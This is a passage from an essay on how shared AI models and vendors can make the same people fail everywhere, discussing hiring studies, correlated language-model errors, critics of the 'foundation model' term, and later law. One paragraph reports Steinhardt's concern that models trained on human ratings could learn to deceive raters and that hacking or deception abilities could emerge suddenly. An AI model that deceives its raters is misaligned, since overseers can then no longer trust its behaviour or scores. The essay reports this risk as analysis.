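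These figures may be skewed because people who are rejected probably keep applying, so the records may contain more long runs of rejection than a random set of applicants would produce. A simulation in the same study partly addresses this. The researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run them through 495 models, which produced usable results for 939 applicants. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models. The researchers then assumed that each person applied only to jobs connected to their real choices, meaning jobs whose models had also assessed someone who applied where they did. Under that assumption, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

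The exact number 25 is somewhat uncertain, since 0.1 percent of 939 people is about one person. It is also far more applications than most people sent. The average applicant sent 1.24 to positions screened by pymetrics, and only 19 people in the dataset sent 20 or more. Applicants could also apply elsewhere, and the data do not show who ended up without work, so the study does not refute Hedden and Raghavan's point that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one. It measures something closer to exclusion in Creel's sense, where no human ever considers the application.

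### The comparison with 108 large firms

To find out whether ordinary hiring shows the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. The results were close to what independent decisions would produce. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9 percent heard from nobody, compared with an expected 33.3 percent. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess they found may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

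This is the right kind of comparison, but a difference between the two sets of applicants weakens it. Kline and his colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, so employers who decide separately will still tend to reject the weaker ones, which is the problem of hard cases again. Bommasani and colleagues also counted résumés as one applicant if they matched on name, race, gender and several other traits, even though the home addresses differed, so each set of applications did not represent a single invented person. A better test would send the same real people through several unrelated vendors, but nobody outside the vendors has the data for it.

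### Racial disparities by position

US regulators use the "four-fifths rule" to decide when a hiring process deserves scrutiny. They divide the rate at which an employer selects members of a group by the rate for the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 indicates adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the data in this way and found no cause for concern.

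Pooling can hide disparities because they run in different directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
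|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths rule, but the total across jobs passes. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3 percent. Those positions received 25.9 percent of applications from Black applicants and 14.7 percent of those from Asian applicants, respectively. (The summary gives 25.9 percent as the share of Black applicants, but that share is 30.7 percent.) These are probably underestimates, since most applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did.

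*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Creel telling the Financial Times that when one vendor dominates, "their quirks or shortfalls can be present across that entire sector". The racial figures are weaker evidence for this than the repeated rejections, because separate tools at 156 employers could also disadvantage Black applicants in some positions, and the study has no comparable group of employers with separate tools. Adverse impact also does not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to justify its method.

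The study has no data on how well anyone performed at work, so it cannot show whether the rejections were justified. Some applicants may have been excluded by a quirk, and others may have been people who would have done the job badly. In Creel and Hellman's terms, the study measures repetition but not arbitrariness. It also supports only the claim about shared vendors, because its models are classifiers trained on game results, not adapted foundation models, and its data end just as employers were gaining access to chatbots.

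### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, with 71 models, and 42 percent of the time on another, with 349. If models picked wrong answers at random, the rates would be 33 and 13 percent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

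They also simulated hiring with 20 language models, 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20 percent got none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable. If all the firms used one model for the same job description, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Using different models therefore greatly reduces the share of people rejected everywhere, but far less than independent rankings would. When each firm could hire only one person, the people who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted if the firms shared a model.

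How much of the agreement is surprising depends on the baseline. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But the only way to tell which questions are hard is to see which ones models get wrong. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models' similarity seemed to vanish because the method treated shared mistakes as signs of hard questions. The similarity reappeared as they added other companies' models. The same data could therefore come from models that have little in common or from models so alike that none provides a contrast.

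Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller open models. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation among the leading models. However, the adjustment would miss questions that are hard only for strong models, because the researchers estimated difficulty from the smaller models, whose errors were only weakly related to those of the leading ones.

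These three companies train their own foundation models, so a shared model does not explain the overlap in their errors. The overlap suggests that an employer may not escape a common mistake by switching suppliers, but it does not show what happens when many employers adapt the same model. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* comes closer to testing that, using 50 language models, six prediction tasks of the kind that affect people's lives, and four versions of the prompt. It finds that the models are similar but that systematic exclusion is rare. Changing the prompt somewhat changed a single model's predictions, so employers who share a foundation model but write their own prompts would not all reject exactly the same people.

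## How the report was received

In 2021, people argued far more about the term "foundation model" than about Creel's warning. Four extended commentaries from that autumn never mention her, and only one uses "homogenization" as "Ethics of scale" does.

The press noticed the word "homogenization" on the day the report came out, when Sullivan (2021) published *Tech Industry AI is getting dangerously homogenized say Stanford experts*. In Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021), Percy Liang warned that any bias in a shared model "risks being amplified in a way that everyone inherits". He told VentureBeat that homogenization could worsen historical inequities and centralize power. He was using the word in the introduction's sense, not Creel's.

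Discover Magazine's *The Coming Identity Crisis for AI* takes more from Creel's section, quoting the passage on professional norms and repeating the example of Clearview AI, which built facial recognition software from photos it had collected online without consent. The article credits all this to "Bommasani and co", which is normal for a report with more than 100 authors. The absence of Creel's name from the coverage is therefore weak evidence of how many people read her section.

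### The quarrel over the name

The argument about the name became public at the center's launch workshop on 23 and 24 August. Jitendra Malik, who works on computer vision at Berkeley, said there that the models were "castles in the air". Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, wrote that he liked the method of training one big model and adapting it, which his own group had helped to pioneer. He objected to the word "foundation" because it implied that language models were a template for all AI research. In his view, AI also needs perception and action in a physical world, which these models lacked. He acknowledged that the Stanford authors might not have meant to claim so much.

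Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, made a similar complaint and four others. They argued that a foundation has to be reliable, as an operating system is for the programs that run on it, and that GPT-3 was not. When they described a thirsty person adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. They also accused the report of:

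- assuming that researchers would somehow solve the models' problems
- ignoring linguistics, psychology and older kinds of machine learning
- overlooking how little the models had changed practical AI outside a few uses such as translation and web search
- encouraging the whole field to neglect the alternatives.

Marcus and Davis do not discuss "Ethics of scale", but some of what they say bears on it. One objection is that if few products depended on foundation models, few people could suffer the same failure from many products. That objection soon became outdated, since ChatGPT gained 100 million users in 50 days, as Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) note in *Ecosystem Graphs*. Marcus and Davis also call the models' failures "erratic" and "unsystematic". If that were strictly true, different products would tend to fail different people, and outcome homogenization would be rare. But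 a failure that looks erratic to one user can still recur whenever the same kind of input comes up. They also say that OpenAI had refused them proper scientific access to GPT-3 for over a year, which illustrates why "Ethics of scale" calls for someone other than the developer to choose the testers.

In the report, Bommasani and colleagues had explained why they chose the name "foundation model". They considered "language model" too narrow, and thought "pretrained model" described the technique but not its social importance. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that the model is unfinished and needs adapting. They also wrote that they could not tell whether the foundation was trustworthy. In October, Bommasani and Liang added that the center had considered names such as "polymodel" and "pluripotent model", then held a tournament among the candidates. They had avoided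 "foundational" because it suggests fundamental principles, whereas a foundation can be shaky, and they denied that these models alone were the foundation of AI.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich had called foundation models "foundations of sand" on Twitter, but in a discussion published by AIhub (2021) he said that the report gave "a pretty good rationale" for the term "foundation model". The text supports the authors' account of what they meant by it. Marcus and Davis still have a point, because most people who come across the term will never read the explanation and will probably think of a foundation as something solid.

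### Stanford and the AI ethics researchers

Other critics objected to Stanford's role. In December 2020, Google had fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. It later fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute called the term "foundation models" "an attempt at erasure". She said people who searched for the new name would not find the history of Gebru's dismissal or the earlier criticism.

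Whittaker also said that these models already had a name, large language models, but that is not quite right, because "foundation models" covers image models too. The report cites the paper by Gebru and her co-authors in the first paragraph of its introduction, but this does not change what a search engine finds. Bommasani and Liang conceded that the new name might obscure or even erase some of the history, but argued that it also makes the old criticisms more serious, since a flaw matters more in a model that many applications depend on. To support this defense of the name, they referred readers to "Inequity and fairness" and Creel's section, "Ethics of scale", and they thanked her for commenting on their post.

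Stanford had invited Gebru, Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender, another author of the disputed paper, to the workshop. Only Mitchell accepted, and she said her first reaction had been to decline. She gave a keynote called "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI" in the same session as Creel's talk on homogenization.

Bender asked on Twitter whether "Don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions. Her complaint fits the program that Stanford CRFM published, since none of its ten discussion questions is directly about whether anyone should build these models. But "Ethics of scale" has a part devoted to when not to build them, so the complaint doesn't apply there.

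Bender also feared that exaggerated claims for these models would take attention and support from all other kinds of research. Malik urged universities to back many approaches, because in his experience AI researchers over-invest in the current one. Both were worried about homogenization of methods, though neither used the word. Bommasani and Liang replied that attention to foundation models need not displace other work. A month later, Davis told Tech Monitor that it was already hard to publish a paper that did not use a large language model. Suspicion of Stanford's motives lasted into the next year, when The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’* described a controversy over whether the term was a bid for "intellectual hegemony".

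### Commentaries on homogenization

In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt agreed that emergence and homogenization were the two most important themes. His main criticism was that the report did not follow them to their logical conclusions.

Steinhardt uses "emergence" to mean that a change in quantity can bring a change in kind, often suddenly, as when ice melts. For example, GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic appeared with a 30-fold increase in model size. He therefore expected other abilities, including hacking and deception, to arrive with little warning. Models that learn from human ratings could be rewarded for deception, because misleading the raters is one way to get a good score. Homogenization adds to the danger by slowing the response, because models and data are hard to replace when so much depends on them. He estimated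 that a new ability takes between six months and five years to become ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology.

Steinhardt quotes only the introduction's definition of homogenization and does not discuss Creel's. "Ethics of scale" also anticipates part of his point about institutions, noting that decades passed between the Tuskegee syphilis experiments and the rules that now protect people in medical research. He adds the idea that sharing a model itself causes delay. The report's introduction suggests the opposite, that improving one model immediately benefits everything built on it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the flaw. A developer can quickly distribute a fix it knows how to make, but Steinhardt points out that even known problems such as harmful stereotypes remained unfixed. If he is right about inertia, a flaw that shuts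 somebody out of many jobs could also last longer.

In *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021), Blodgett and Madaio, both at Microsoft Research, used the report's own warning about homogenization to criticize its section on education. Ali Malik and the section's other contributors had argued that foundation models could help provide education for all learners. Blodgett and Madaio explain in a footnote that by homogenization they mean uniform outcomes, as in the report's chapter on society, not uniform methods. Their argument is closer to Creel's section than those of the other commentators of 2021, although they do not name her.

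Blodgett and Madaio argue that training data carries assumptions about how to teach. The education section suggested that models could learn to give feedback from Stack Overflow, a programming forum whose culture, they say, often excludes women and beginners. It also suggested training on lecture videos, although research has found active learning more effective, and on the largely English books of Project Gutenberg. A model trained on such material could spread one style of teaching to classrooms everywhere. Automatic feedback on essays could push students who speak minority dialects to write like the majority. They also cite free online university courses, which were supposed to reach people who could not afford college, but most of those who completed them were already well educated, and the platforms favored lectures.

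Blodgett and Madaio's criticism exposes a tension in the report, which warns about spreading a dominant perspective but also proposes models for use across many schools. Most of the harm they describe is cultural, but it would become outcome homogenization in Creel's main sense if, for example, every writing tool marked down the same student's dialect. The comparison with online courses is imperfect, because a school can probably adapt a foundation model more easily than a recorded lecture. Blodgett and Madaio doubt that adapting the model would be enough, since teachers would still have little say in the choice of data or the original training.

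Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, examine homogenization of methods, which they call "unification". They question whether unification is a virtue in machine learning just because it is one in physics. Physicists can expect a common theory to work because all matter consists of the same particles. The Transformer, the network design behind most foundation models, has no such justification. It does not resemble the brain, and researchers struggle to explain its success. Fishman and Hancox-Li grant that a shared tool helps people in different fields use each other's work. But once researchers have built their software and skills around one method, the alternatives may look worse partly because nobody has invested in them. Scientists also lose the chance to check a result by an independent method.

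Unlike the commentators of 2021, they discuss Creel by name. They summarize her argument with Hellman and add that unification strengthens it, because fewer models then make decisions in more areas of life. They cite the journal article for this rather than "Ethics of scale", although they cite the Stanford report throughout. Their summary changes the argument slightly by saying that arbitrariness at scale adds a wrong of its own, whereas for Creel and Hellman the wrong is the repeated exclusion.

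The claim that unified methods lead to fewer decision-makers also needs more support. Two banks can train Transformers on data from different customers and reject different people. Fishman and Hancox-Li themselves distinguish the Transformer design from a shared model. For example, they do not count AlphaFold, a Transformer that predicts protein structures, as a foundation model.

Later discussion, such as Hedden and Raghavan's critique, has also centered on Creel's own work.

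### The term in law

Lawmakers took up the term "foundation model" within two years. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act that defined such a model as one "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). This wording is close to the report's. In another passage, quoted by the law firm Fieldfisher, the Parliament noted that developers can reuse each foundation model in "countless downstream" systems, which is also the starting point of "Ethics of scale."

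The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead. The definition, which appears in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, still mentions self-supervision at scale but emphasizes the range of tasks a model can perform. The EU chose almost the same name that Bommasani and colleagues had rejected because it left out the need to adapt the model.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the term "dual-use foundation model" in the United States. A report by NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, draws on the order's definitions and again describes a model trained on broad data. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a new order in 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models" and aimed to expand voluntary national security oversight of them. Its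 cybersecurity provisions are closer to the dangers Steinhardt described than to those in Creel's section. Neither the European nor the American definitions refer to repeated failures that affect the same people.

### Ecosystem Graphs

Bommasani, Creel and other colleagues took up the section's call for documentation in *Ecosystem Graphs*. The paper presents a public map of datasets, models and applications, with links showing which ones depend on others. Each entry has a card with details such as the license and the organization responsible. The result is roughly the label called for in "Ethics of scale." One chain runs from LAION-5B, a dataset of images from the web, to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and from there to an editing tool that the company Stability AI offers to the public.

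By 16 March 2023, the map covered 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organizations, with 356 links between them. This was a small selection, since Hugging Face alone offered more than 150,000 models. The team chose entries by hand for their social importance or impact, or to represent a wider class, and called its search "somewhat ad hoc".

Secrecy was a bigger obstacle. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the datasets behind GPT-4, companies rarely described the models in their products, and outsiders could not list every application built on ChatGPT. A rejected applicant could use the map to find which model an employer's software relied on only if someone had made that information public. Even then, researchers would have to test whether products built on that model fail the same people.

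Disclosure has not become easier since then. In December 2025, Stanford HAI published "Transparency in AI is on the Decline", an article by Bommasani, Liang and two colleagues.
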